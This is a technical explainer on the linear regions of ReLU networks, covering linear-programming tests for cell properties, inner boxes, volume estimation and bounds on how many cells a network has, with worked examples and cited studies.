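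The set can also consist of outputs. On the cell the output is y = Cx + d, so the condition Gy ≤ h becomes the input condition GCx ≤ h − Gd. Vincent and Schwager use this to find the inputs that lead to a forbidden output. For instance, the example network's output can't be 0.5 or more on the triangle while x1 is at least 0.6. The output condition becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.

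Logemann and Veith also use the test to decide which cells are neighbours, connecting two cells if their closed polytopes share any point. This gives more neighbours than the facet rule. For example, the cells 101 and 011 of the example meet only at the origin, but the LP still finds an intersection. To check whether two cells share a side, one can turn a row on which they disagree into an equation and apply the interior test to the remaining rows of both cells. For 101 and 111, the equation is x2 = 0 and the best t is 1/2, so they share a side. For 101 and 011, with the equation x1 = 0, the best t is 0, so they do not.

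### Does the cell go on forever?

Every cell is bounded when the domain box is included, but without it some cells must extend to infinity, because finitely many bounded sets cannot cover the whole input space. In the example, only one of the seven cells, the triangle, is bounded without the box. Liu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 21 of its 27 cells are bounded.

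A non-empty cell is unbounded exactly when there is a nonzero direction d with Ad ≤ 0. Moving along d never increases the left side of any row, so an input can move that way forever without leaving the cell. For the triangle, the conditions are −d1 ≤ 0, −d2 ≤ 0 and d1 + d2 ≤ 0. Only d = (0, 0) satisfies all three, so the triangle is bounded. For the rectangle 101, d = (0, −1) satisfies the conditions, so the cell would extend downwards forever without the square.

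Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, turned this into an algorithm at RICAM, an Austrian institute for applied mathematics. It starts from an input x₀:

1. Run the network on x₀ and compute the cell's inequalities from the activation pattern, with the same kind of matrix products as in the previous section. Remove identical rows.
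2. Check whether any direction d other than zero has Ad = 0. If so, the cell is unbounded. This is always the case if the network has fewer neurons than inputs.
3. Otherwise, look for one multiplier yᵢ per row, each at least 1, such that the rows weighted by these multipliers add up to zero: Aᵀy = 0. The LP minimises the sum of the multipliers, but all that matters is whether any solution exists. If one does, the cell is bounded.

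The multipliers rule out an escape direction because Aᵀy = 0 means the entries of Ad, weighted by y, add up to zero for every d. If no entry of Ad is positive and every weight is at least 1, all the entries must be zero, which step 2 has already excluded. Conversely, a bounded cell always has such multipliers, by a lemma that Stiemke published in 1915. For the triangle, y = (1, 1, 1) works, since (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) add up to zero. For 101, the rows are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no multipliers work because only the second row has a nonzero second entry.

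The motive for the algorithm is a worry that classifiers can confidently label meaningless images. Ponomarchuk and colleagues restate a 2019 theorem by Hein and colleagues: for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number makes a softmax classifier arbitrarily confident in some class. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights on any cell. Once the multiplier is large enough, the scaled input stays in one unbounded cell. The scores there are affine, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing with the multiplier, and softmax turns a large gap into a probability close to 1.

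Ponomarchuk and colleagues also make a broader claim in their abstract, that earlier work has shown unbounded cells and cells of large volume to be prone to containing adversarial inputs, which are inputs constructed to make the network fail. But their outlook lists the relation between cells and adversarial inputs as an open question, and their experiments deal with running time and numerical trouble. The theorem is about inputs far from the data, so it does not cover the most familiar kind of adversarial input, a tiny change to an ordinary image, and it matters little for a controller whose sensors have a fixed range.

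### What it costs

Take the policy from the previous section, with 12 inputs and 152 rows per cell, and give it four outputs.

| Question | LPs per cell | For this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, flat or with interior | 1 | 1 |
| Largest ball | 1 | 1 |
| Facets | 1 per row | 152 |
| Bounding box | 2 per input | 24 |
| Output range | 2 per output | 8 |
| Meets a given polytope | 1 | 1 |
| Unbounded | at most 1 | 1 |

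Finding the facets takes by far the most computation, but the bounding box can reduce it. We can compute the maximum of aᵢ · x over a box without an LP by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. If this maximum is strictly below bᵢ, the row never touches the cell and we can drop it. The inequality must be strict because the maximum for a facet can equal bᵢ. For example, the triangle's row −x1 ≤ 0 is a facet, and its maximum over the bounding box is exactly 0.

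Vincent and Schwager report that this filter finds as many as 90 per cent of the redundant rows. If 30 of the policy's 152 rows were facets, the filter would remove about 110 of the 122 redundant ones. The program would then solve 24 LPs for the box and 42 for the remaining rows, a total of 66 instead of 152. They also tried ray shooting, which follows a line from an interior point to the first row it hits and so proves that the row is a facet without solving an LP, but it brought no further improvement in their tests.

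A warm start saves time within each LP. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set and finishes sooner if it starts close to the optimum. For the bounding box and the output range, only the objective changes between LPs, so the last optimal corner is a valid start for the next one. For the redundancy tests, the same corner of the cell can be the start for every LP, because relaxing a row never excludes that corner. The solver can also stop as soon as aᵢ · x exceeds bᵢ, since the row is then known to be a facet. Interior-point methods benefit much less from a warm start.

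For a 600-neuron network that predicts a pendulum's motion, Vincent and Schwager listed 2,781 cells in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop, or about 31 milliseconds per cell, including the time spent computing the outputs each cell leads to. For a model of an aircraft that taxis along a runway and steers by camera, listing 93,298 cells took 44 hours on a desktop computer, or about 1.7 seconds per cell. Both networks have only two inputs. A single cell therefore takes little time, and the total time depends mostly on how many cells there are.

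### Rounding, tolerance and thin cells

A neuron is on when its sum is strictly positive, but LP solvers only accept ≤ and ≥, because a problem with strict inequalities may have no solution. For example, no value maximises x1 subject to x1 < 1, since there is always a larger one that is still below 1. Using ≥ instead of > leaves the output correct, but a pattern that no input produces can then define a flat set, which passes the emptiness test. Liu and colleagues therefore check that a set has full dimension before they count it as a cell.

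Solvers also work with rounded numbers and accept points that violate a row by up to a small tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. How far outside the cell such a point can lie depends on the row's scale. If the triangle's third row were 10⁻⁶x1 + 10⁻⁶x2 ≤ 10⁻⁶, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would admit the point (1, 1), which is well outside. Many solvers rescale rows, but it is safer to divide each row by the length of its coefficient vector beforehand, so that the tolerance is a distance.

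The choice of solver also matters. Ponomarchuk and colleagues tested their algorithm on the function max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2), applied repeatedly to its own output. The basic interior-point solver in the Python library SciPy failed on some of these problems, but the HiGHS solver succeeded. Applying the function L times produces slopes of 3ᴸ on intervals of width 3⁻ᴸ, so badly scaled rows are a plausible cause of the failures.

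Scaling does not help when the cell is thinner than the tolerance. Suppose the second layer of the example had another neuron, identical to neuron 3 except for a bias of 1.00000001. Its boundary would run alongside neuron 3's at a distance of at most 10⁻⁸, with a chain of very thin cells in between. A program that discards every cell with a radius below 10⁻⁷ would discard all of them. Their total area is negligible, and discarding them would barely affect the output range because the network is continuous and not steep there. But the chain separates the region where f = 0 from the rest of the square. A program that starts at (0.1, 0.1) and moves between neighboring cells, treating the thin cells as empty, would never reach the other side and would miss almost half the square.

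Keeping doubtful cells and rows is generally safer than dropping them. An extra row in the list of facets adds one more test later, but a missing row can cause a neighbouring cell to be missed. For output ranges, however, dropping a row is safe because it can only enlarge the set, so the computed maximum may be too high but never too low.

An LP solver can also return a multiplier for each row, and these multipliers give a short proof that one can check without trusting the solver when a result has to be certain. In the intersection example, adding x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, −x1 ≤ −0.6 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so no input satisfies all three. For the largest output on the triangle, adding −x1 ≤ 0 and −x2 ≤ 0 shows that 1 − x1 − x2 is at most 1. The stored weights of a network are fractions with a power of two in the denominator, so a program can compute the rows and add them without rounding.

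## How are inner boxes and volumes computed?

Linear programs find a cell's facets, but a list of 30 facets in 12 inputs doesn't show a reader where the cell is. An inner box is easier to read because its sides are parallel to the axes, so it gives one interval per input. The box lies wholly inside the cell, so any combination of values from these intervals is in the cell. On the triangle 111 of the example network, whether x1 can be 0.7 depends on x2, because of the row x1 + x2 ≤ 1. In the box where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 0.5, they can vary independently, and the output is 1 − x1 − x2 throughout.

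The independence of a box's intervals can also be useful in hardware. Sharifi Kolarijani, Bregman and colleagues (2018), in *A Decentralized Event-Based Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control*, design a controller for systems whose sensors are far apart, such as water treatment plants. The controller sends the sensors a sequence of boxes around the states it expects, and a sensor reports only when its measurement leaves its interval. A sensor could not make this check on its own with a general polytope.

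The bounding box also gives one interval per input, but it usually contains points outside the cell. An input in the inner box is in the cell, and an input outside the bounding box is not. For any other input, one has to check the rows.

### When does a box fit inside a cell?

Let x be the lowest corner of the box and y the list of its side lengths, so the box runs from x to x + y. Every point z in the box must satisfy every row a · z ≤ b. Because the cell is convex, checking the corners would be enough, but a 12-dimensional box has 4,096 corners. With the 152 rows of the policy from the previous sections, that makes 622,592 inequalities. According to *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019), an earlier formulation by Amenta had this exponential number of constraints.

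In fact, one corner per row is enough. As in the bounding-box filter for redundant rows, a · z is largest where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper end xⱼ + yⱼ and every other input is at its lower end xⱼ. The maximum is therefore a · x + a⁺ · y, where a⁺ keeps the positive entries of a and replaces the others by zero. For all rows together, the box fits exactly when

Ax + A⁺y ≤ b, with y ≥ 0.

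This is still one inequality per row, but in 24 unknowns instead of 12. Logemann and Veith use this form of the condition and credit their method to *Inner and outer approximations of polytopes using boxes* (Torrisi, Filippi and Bemporad, 2004).

For the triangle, the rows become −x1 ≤ 0, −x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 + y1 + y2 ≤ 1. The first two have no positive coefficients, so they restrict only the lowest corner. A finished box is also easy to check by substituting x and y into the condition, without trusting the solver that found them.

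### The largest box

The volume of the box is the product of its side lengths. Maximising a product of positive numbers is the same as maximising its logarithm, so the problem is

maximise ln y1 + … + ln yd subject to Ax + A⁺y ≤ b.

This is a convex program, which here means maximising a concave function (one whose graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points) over a convex set. Logemann and Veith call it an LP, but the logarithm is not linear. The problem is still tractable because any local maximum is also a global one.

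The distinction matters in practice because an LP over a polytope always has an optimal corner, and here a corner can correspond to a box with zero volume. For the triangle, the feasible set consists of all x1, x2, y1 and y2 that are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Its five corners are the origin and the four points with a single 1 and three zeros. At each of them, at least one of the side lengths y1 and y2 is zero, so the box has no area. The best box has x = (0, 0) and y = (1/2, 1/2), which is halfway between two of those corners.

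The problem therefore needs a solver that accepts logarithms. Behroozi gives an interior-point algorithm that finds a box with at least 1 − ε times the largest possible volume. For d inputs and n inequalities, its running time grows as (d³ + d²n)√n log(n/ε). Maximising the sum of the side lengths instead would be an LP, but on the triangle every box with y1 + y2 = 1 would then be optimal, including flat ones with zero area.

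A box with positive sides exists only if the cell has an interior, so it is best to run the interior test first. The largest box has unique side lengths, but it may not have a unique position. In a long slanted strip, for example, the box can slide along the strip. Unlike the largest ball, the largest box does not depend on the units of the inputs, because switching an input from metres to centimetres only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms.

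In the example network, five of the seven cells are boxes. The largest box in the triangle covers half of its area. The largest box in the cell 110 runs from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 2) and covers 2.25 of the cell's area of 3.5. Together, the seven inner boxes cover 14.5 of the square's area of 16. In a trained network, inner boxes will usually cover a much smaller share of the area, because few of the network's boundaries are parallel to the axes.

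### Fixing the proportions

There is a real LP for a slightly different problem. Choose the proportions of the box in advance as a list r of positive numbers, and set y = λr. Only the scale λ is then unknown:

maximise λ subject to Ax + λA⁺r ≤ b.

The entries of A⁺r are fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear program with only d + 1 unknowns. Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues use this kind of simplification. They show that finding their largest box is a convex program, then offer an LP, based on an earlier approach, that gives a suboptimal box.

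The result is always a valid inner box, but its size depends on r. Setting all entries of r equal gives the largest cube. Using the proportions of the bounding box is often more sensible, but requires two more LPs per input.

### A parallelogram and its area

Logemann and Veith illustrate the method on the parallelogram |−x + 3y| ≤ 10, |2x + y| ≤ 10, where x and y are now the two inputs. The parallelogram is symmetric about the origin, so we can centre the box there. If a box fits, so does its reflection through the origin, and so does the average of the two, which is centred and has the same sides. The centred box spans −p to p in x and −q to q in y, and it fits when p + 3q ≤ 10 and 2p + q ≤ 10. The product pq is largest where both are equalities, at p = 4 and q = 2, which gives an area of 32, as in the paper. The LP gives an area of 25 for a square and about 28.4 for a box with the proportions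 of the bounding box (4 to 3).

In the coordinates u = −x + 3y and v = 2x + y, the parallelogram is a square with sides of length 20 and an area of 400. The change of coordinates multiplies every area by 7, the absolute value of the determinant (−1)(1) − (3)(2), so the parallelogram's exact area is 400/7, or about 57.14. The box fills 56 per cent of it. Logemann and Veith report an area of 53.88 and a share of 59.4 per cent.

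The most likely explanation is random sampling. Logemann and Veith computed their volumes with the polytope library of TuLiP, a toolbox from the California Institute of Technology. According to TuLiP's *Polytope package (brief) tutorial*, some properties, such as the volume, may "require sampling or solving an optimization problem". In Caltech's *Source code for polytope.polytope* (2011), the program draws random points in the bounding box and multiplies the share that satisfy all the rows by the box's volume. It uses 500 points for two inputs, 3,000 for three and 10,000 for more.

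The parallelogram's bounding box is 80/7 wide and 60/7 high, so the box's area is 97.96. Each of the 500 points that lands inside the parallelogram adds 97.96/500, or about 0.196, to the estimate, so 53.88 corresponds to 275 hits. The true area corresponds to about 292 hits, with a standard deviation of 11, so roughly one run in eight would be at least this far off.

Only about one in 20 numbers with two decimals would fit this well by chance, but the fit doesn't prove where the number came from. Logemann and Veith cite a 2024 version of the library, which has since become an independent package, according to Polytope's project page. The error hardly matters for their purpose, because the volume only sets the size of each cell's mark in a graph of the policy.

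### Why linear programs do not give the volume

A region's volume can't be the optimal value of an LP with the same right-hand sides as the region's rows. As the right-hand sides change, the optimal value is piecewise linear because it depends on a single corner, whereas the volume depends on the whole shape and is piecewise polynomial, with degree up to d. For example, if we replace the triangle's third row with x1 + x2 ≤ s, the largest x1 is s, but the area is s²/2.

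Solving many LPs and combining the results is unlikely to help in general. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, showed that computing the volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polyhedron is given by its facets or its corners. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign replaced by a plus. Computing it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

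For some polytopes, computing the volume means counting the possible orders of the inputs by size. One example is the unit cube with added rows such as x1 ≤ x3 that specify which of two inputs is larger. The d inputs have d! possible orders, and each order takes up the same share of the cube, so the volume is the fraction of orders that satisfy all the rows. With three inputs and the rows x1 ≤ x3 and x2 ≤ x3, two of the six orders remain, so the volume is 1/3. Brightwell and Winkler proved that this counting problem is #P-hard, a result that Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) describe as a strong improvement on the earlier ones.

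These polytopes are also cells of very simple networks. A first-layer neuron with the sum x1 − x3 adds the constraint x1 ≤ x3 when it is off. So there is no known fast way to compute the exact volume of every cell, even with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1.

Computing the volume is hard because of the number of inputs. If that number is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time, according to the entry *Volume* in an online catalogue of polytope problems at TU Darmstadt.

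### Triangulation

The catalogue's method for a fixed number of inputs first computes all the corners of the polytope and how its faces fit together. It then cuts the polytope into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. In d dimensions, a simplex has d + 1 corners. Its volume is the absolute value of a determinant divided by d!, where the columns of the matrix are the edges from one corner to the others. The volume of the polytope is the sum of the simplices' volumes.

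Cutting the parallelogram along the diagonal from (20/7, 30/7) to (−20/7, −30/7) gives two triangles. The one on the right has its third corner at (40/7, −10/7). Its edges from (20/7, 30/7) are (20/7, −40/7) and (−40/7, −60/7), with a determinant of −400/7, so its area is 200/7. The other triangle has the same area, so the total is again 400/7.

Computing a cell's exact volume is hard when the cell has many corners. A cell with 12 inputs and 30 facets can have up to 168,245 corners, and dividing it into simplices may take many more simplices than that. Exact programs generally become impractical between 10 and 15 inputs, depending on the polytope.

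### Rejection sampling

The method in the TuLiP library is called rejection sampling because it discards the points that fall outside the cell. If the cell fills a share p of its bounding box, a volume estimate from N points has a typical relative error of √((1 − p)/(pN)). For the parallelogram, p is 7/12, so 500 points give an error of about 3.8 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 7,100 points. The method is adequate for two inputs.

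As the number of inputs d grows, p can become tiny. For example, the simplex in which every input is at least 0 and their sum is at most 1 has volume 1/d!. With two inputs, this is the triangle 111. The simplex's bounding box is the unit cube, so on average one point in d! is a hit.

Inner boxes have a similar problem. The side lengths of a box in this simplex add up to at most 1, so its volume is largest when each side is 1/d. The largest box has volume 1/dᵈ and fills d!/dᵈ of the simplex.

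| Inputs | Share filled by the largest box | Tries per hit | Expected hits in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 6 | 1,667 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 120 | 83 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 3,628,800 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 0.0054% | 479,001,600 | 0.00002 |

With ten inputs and 10,000 points, the 2011 code would return a volume of zero in about 99.7 per cent of runs. If one point landed in the cell, it would return a volume 363 times too large. A result of zero from such a program therefore doesn't mean that the cell is empty or flat.

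The volumes of the inner box and the bounding box are rigorous lower and upper bounds on the cell's volume, but they can be very far apart. For the simplex with ten inputs, the bounds are 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, and the true volume is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

An inner box can cover very little of a cell even when there are only two inputs. Behroozi cites a theorem by Radziszewski that every convex polygon contains a rectangle with at least half its area, and one by Hadwiger that guarantees a box with at least 1/dᵈ of the volume in d dimensions, but both allow rotated boxes. For example, the diagonal strip |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.01 in the unit square has an area of about 0.02. The side lengths of an axis-parallel box inside it add up to at most 0.02, so the largest such box has an area of 0.0001, or about 0.5% of the strip. A rotated box would fill nearly all of the strip, but its constraints would again link the inputs.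 Finding the largest rotated box is also a non-convex problem, which Behroozi formulates with a constraint for every corner.

One can estimate the volumes of all the cells at once by drawing points from the whole domain box, running the network on each and counting how often each activation pattern occurs. Every point lands in some cell, so none is wasted. With 10,000 points, a cell that fills 1 per cent of the domain gets about 100 hits, which gives a relative error of about 10 per cent in its estimated volume, but very small cells get no hits.

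### Random walks

Better estimators avoid the one-in-d! problem by splitting the estimate into many steps. They start with a ball inside the cell, such as the Chebyshev ball, and repeatedly double its volume until it contains the whole cell. Each doubling increases the volume of the part of the cell inside the ball by a factor of at most two, so a random point in the larger part has at least a one-in-two chance of lying in the smaller part. A moderate number of points is therefore enough to estimate the ratio of the larger volume to the smaller. Multiplying the known volume of the first ball by these ratios gives an estimate of the cell's volume. For the simplex with ten inputs, 37 doublings are enough.

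The remaining difficulty is to draw random points from the part of the cell inside a ball, since drawing them from a bounding box would bring back the old problem. One solution is a random walk known as hit-and-run:

1. Start at a point inside the set and choose a random direction.
2. Compute where the line in that direction leaves the set on either side. This takes simple arithmetic for each row and for the ball.
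3. Jump to a random point on the segment between the two exits, and repeat.

After enough steps, the position is almost uniformly distributed, whatever the starting point was.

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found the first random-walk algorithm that estimates volume with a guarantee. According to the TU Darmstadt catalogue, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true volume with probability at least 3/4, and the running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Running the algorithm enough times and taking the median makes the probability of a larger error as small as desired. The original version was only of theoretical interest because its running time grew roughly as d²³. Later work reduced the exponent to 3 for bodies that are not too elongated.

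Estimating volume efficiently seems to require randomness. Lovasz and Simonovits recall that a deterministic algorithm needs exponential time to approximate a convex body's volume even very roughly if it knows the body only through an oracle that tests points and returns a separating hyperplane for those outside. This limit doesn't strictly apply to a cell, because its inequalities are all known, but no comparable deterministic method is known for that case either.

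Practical software usually takes far fewer steps than the proofs require, so its error has to be measured by experiment. A 2025 tutorial from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, uses the volesti package to estimate the volume of a three-dimensional cube and gets 8.61, which is 7.6 per cent above the exact value of 8. Users can ask for a smaller error, but the program then takes longer to run. For a statement like "this law applies on at least a tenth of the operating range", the volume of an inner box is less precise but is guaranteed to be a lower bound.

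### Several boxes per cell

If one box leaves too much of the cell uncovered, we can add more. Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003) present a recursive method in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, a talk on the work behind the 2004 paper. The method finds an inner box, divides the rest of the polytope into smaller polytopes, and repeats this for each one. The aim is to keep both the uncovered volume and the number of boxes small. Logemann and Veith suggest a similar extension for policies.

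The part of a cell outside its inner box is not convex, but it is easy to cut into convex pieces. The first two pieces are the parts of the cell below and above the box's interval for x1. Cutting the remainder the same way along x2, and then along each later input, gives at most two pieces per input. Each piece is described by the cell's rows plus a few more.

On the triangle, the first box leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape, each with a quarter of the original area. The largest box in each smaller triangle again covers half its area. Three boxes therefore cover 75 per cent of the original triangle and seven cover 87.5 per cent, but covering more than 99 per cent takes 127 boxes.

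Doubling the number of boxes roughly halves the uncovered area here, because the small boxes have to line up along a slanted side, which is one-dimensional. With d inputs, the slanted facet has d − 1 dimensions, and halving the uncovered volume takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes, or 512 times as many for ten inputs. All of these boxes have the same affine law, so the reader gets a long list of intervals for a single rule. Logemann and Veith acknowledge that several boxes per cell would make the overview more complex, and leave open whether and in what form the boxes will be useful in practice.

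## How many cells does a network have?

Whether a complete analysis is feasible depends mostly on how many cells the network has. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ cells, one per activation pattern, and usually far fewer.

### One hidden layer

The boundaries of first-layer neurons are hyperplanes, so for a network with one hidden layer we need to know how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut the input space into. In two dimensions the hyperplanes are lines, and we can add them one at a time. A line that crosses k earlier lines at different points has k + 1 sections, and each section cuts one cell in two. The first line therefore adds one cell, the second adds at most two and the third at most three. Counting the undivided plane as one cell, three lines make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 cells.

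The same argument works in d dimensions, where the earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into sections. It gives a maximum of

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

cells, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For three lines this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 again. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky (1975), who also showed that hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position. So almost all one-layer networks with the same n and d have the same number of cells, and training doesn't change it.

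If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern occurs. If there are many more neurons than inputs, the sum is roughly nᵈ/d!, so doubling the neurons multiplies the count by about 2ᵈ. The policy from the earlier sections has 12 inputs and 128 neurons. If all the neurons were in one layer, it would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ cells. That is a tiny fraction of 2¹²⁸, but listing them would still take 26 million years at 31 milliseconds per cell, the speed Vincent and Schwager reached on their pendulum network.

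### How depth multiplies the count

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that deep networks can have many more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. Montúfar and colleagues improved the result with a construction that folds the input space. The simplest case has one input and two neurons per layer:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

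The layer's output t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The inputs x and 1 − x therefore give the same output, so whatever the next layer does to t happens twice in x, once in each half. If the next layer computes the same function, its bend at t = 1/2 appears at both x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. Together with the first layer's bend at x = 1/2, this makes four pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and cut the interval into 1,024 pieces, while 20 neurons in a single layer make at most 21.

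With p neurons, a layer can fold an interval p times. With d inputs, the construction divides each layer into d groups of neurons, and each group folds one input. A layer of n neurons then folds ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ boxes onto a single box, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The last layer cuts this box into as many pieces as the one-layer formula allows, and the folds copy these pieces back to every box. With L layers of n neurons, this gives at least

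(⌊n/d⌋ᵈ)ᴸ⁻¹ × (C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d))

linear regions, and therefore at least as many cells. For two inputs and five layers of four neurons, the result is 4⁴ × 11 = 2,816. The same 20 neurons in one layer make 211 cells.

### Upper bounds

Since each neuron makes at most one flat cut in any cell made by the earlier layers, the one-layer formula limits how many pieces that cell can break into. Multiplying these limits over all layers gives an upper bound. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved on this by taking into account the neurons that are off. Where only k neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most k directions, so later layers have fewer ways to cut the cell. Their bound is the sum of

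C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L from 0 upwards that satisfy three limits. No j may exceed the number of inputs, the width of its own layer, or nᵢ − jᵢ for any earlier layer i.

The example network has two inputs, a first layer of two neurons and a second layer of one neuron. The allowed pairs (j₁, j₂) are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and they contribute 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is the true count. Multiplying the layers' limits gives 8 because it also includes the pair (2, 1), which the new bound excludes for the same reason that the pattern 000 never occurs.

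The bound holds over the whole input space for every fully connected ReLU network without skip connections, whatever its weights. For the policy with two layers of 64 neurons, it gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ cells. The folding construction shows that some network of this shape has at least 10²¹, so the maximum lies between the two. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) gives a general method for deriving such upper bounds and notes that it is unclear how tight they are without matching lower bounds. Serra and colleagues point out that the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, as nᴸᵈ, when the number of inputs d and the number of layers L are fixed and every layer has width n.

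Depth doesn't always increase the number of cells. If the example network had a third input, three neurons in one layer could make all eight patterns, but two neurons followed by one could still make at most seven. Serra and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, one layer can have more cells than several layers of equal width. Narrow early layers are especially restrictive. If the first layer has a single neuron, all later boundaries are parallel.

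### Typical networks

The folding construction relies on carefully chosen weights. If each layer in the ten-layer example produced t/2 instead of t, its output would reach the next layer's bend at 1/2 but never pass it. The later layers would then make no cuts, and the interval would have two pieces instead of 1,024.

Montúfar and colleagues argue that networks with many regions are not isolated exceptions, because a small enough change to the weights never destroys a region. A random network therefore has a nonzero chance of having as many regions, though they acknowledge the chance may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick's companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), describes weights that give close to the maximum number of regions as numerically unstable, since a small random perturbation drastically reduces that number. The two claims are compatible because very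 small regions may survive only very small changes to the weights.

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on the average. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, the expected number of cells that meet a sufficiently large cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)ᵈ/d!

for some constant T. The theorem assumes that:

- the weights are random and have a joint probability density, and no two connections share a weight
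- the biases also have a density, even once all the weights are known
- the gradients of the neurons' sums are bounded on average
- the density of the biases is bounded, so they don't concentrate around particular values.

A network with one input shows why the count stays low. A cell ends where some neuron's sum crosses zero, so a neuron creates many cells only if its sum crosses zero many times. With a random bias, this is likely only if the sum repeatedly swings across a wide range of values. Such swings require steep slopes, like those in the folding example, which double with every layer. If the slopes are moderate, each neuron adds only a few cells per unit of length.

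Depth doesn't appear in the bound, but it can affect T. Hanin and Rolnick can bound the gradients under a standard random initialisation if the layers are wide compared with the network's depth. T isn't guaranteed to stay moderate during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

They argue informally that the total number of cells in the input space should be about Nᵈ/d!, as for a single layer. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this gives an estimate of 96²/2 = 4,608. They trained such networks for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels for random points, a task where more cells should help. The count rose as the networks memorised more points, but it stayed within a small multiple of its initial value. Training failed when there were too many points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they counted the cells along two-dimensional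 slices of the input space, and the number changed little over 20 epochs.

### Later evidence

Gaines and Bi provide an independent check, although this was not their main aim. They trained small networks for 10 epochs to separate three clusters of random points, then listed every cell. The trained counts in the table are their averages, and the other two columns come from the formulas above.

| Inputs | Trained, four layers of 16 | One layer of 64 | Folding construction, four layers of 16 |
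|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | at least 36 million |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | at least 1.4 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | at least 42 billion |
| 5 | 5.0 million | 8.3 million | at least 99 billion |

The trained networks have close to the same number of cells as the one-layer count, and thousands of times fewer than folding can achieve. But with five inputs, the deep networks have about 40 per cent fewer cells than the one-layer count. These are small networks trained briefly on an easy task, so the table gives little evidence about harder tasks.

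Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, found that depth can considerably reduce the number of linear regions when layers are narrow. In a random network with one neuron per layer, any neuron that is off blocks the input from reaching later layers. With ten such layers, Wang's bound on the expected number of regions is only 1.15, whereas ten neurons in one layer make at least 11. Wang also generated 5,000 random networks for each of seven arrangements of ten neurons with seven inputs, and the shallower arrangements tended to have more regions. This doesn't contradict Hanin and Rolnick's theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but their informal argument that depth doesn't affect the average assumes wide layers.

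A typical count can still be too large to list. For the 12-input policy, N¹²/12! is about 4 × 10¹⁶, compared with 10²¹ for the folding construction. The number of inputs affects the count most, because it is the exponent.

### How many sides a cell has

The number of facets per cell is much smaller. Gaines and Bi prove that for almost all weights, the average cell of a network with d inputs has at most 2d facets, whatever the width and depth. This count includes facets shared by two cells and excludes the sides of any domain box.

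In the example network, nine sides separate the seven cells. Each side belongs to two cells, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, sides per cell, which is below the bound of 4.

The proof adds the neurons one at a time, starting with the first layer. In the plane, suppose a new neuron's boundary consists of s segments joined at v corners:

1. Each segment cuts one cell in two, so the neuron adds s cells.
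2. The segments are s new sides. At each corner the boundary crosses an existing side and cuts it in two, which adds v more.
3. Each corner joins two segments, and a segment has at most two ends, so v is at most s.

The neuron therefore adds at most two sides per new cell. We start with one cell and no sides, so there are never more than twice as many sides as cells, and the average cell has at most four sides. In the example, the boundary of neuron 3 has three segments and two corners, so it raises the number of cells from four to seven and the number of sides from four to nine. With more inputs, the boundary is itself a complex with one dimension fewer, and Gaines and Bi apply the same argument to it.

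In a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, cells have at most ten facets on average, so an average of at least 290 of the 300 neuron inequalities are redundant. With all 300 neurons in one layer, the exact average is 9.97 facets. Deep networks in Gaines and Bi's experiments also came close to the limit of ten, averaging 9.80 facets with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons.

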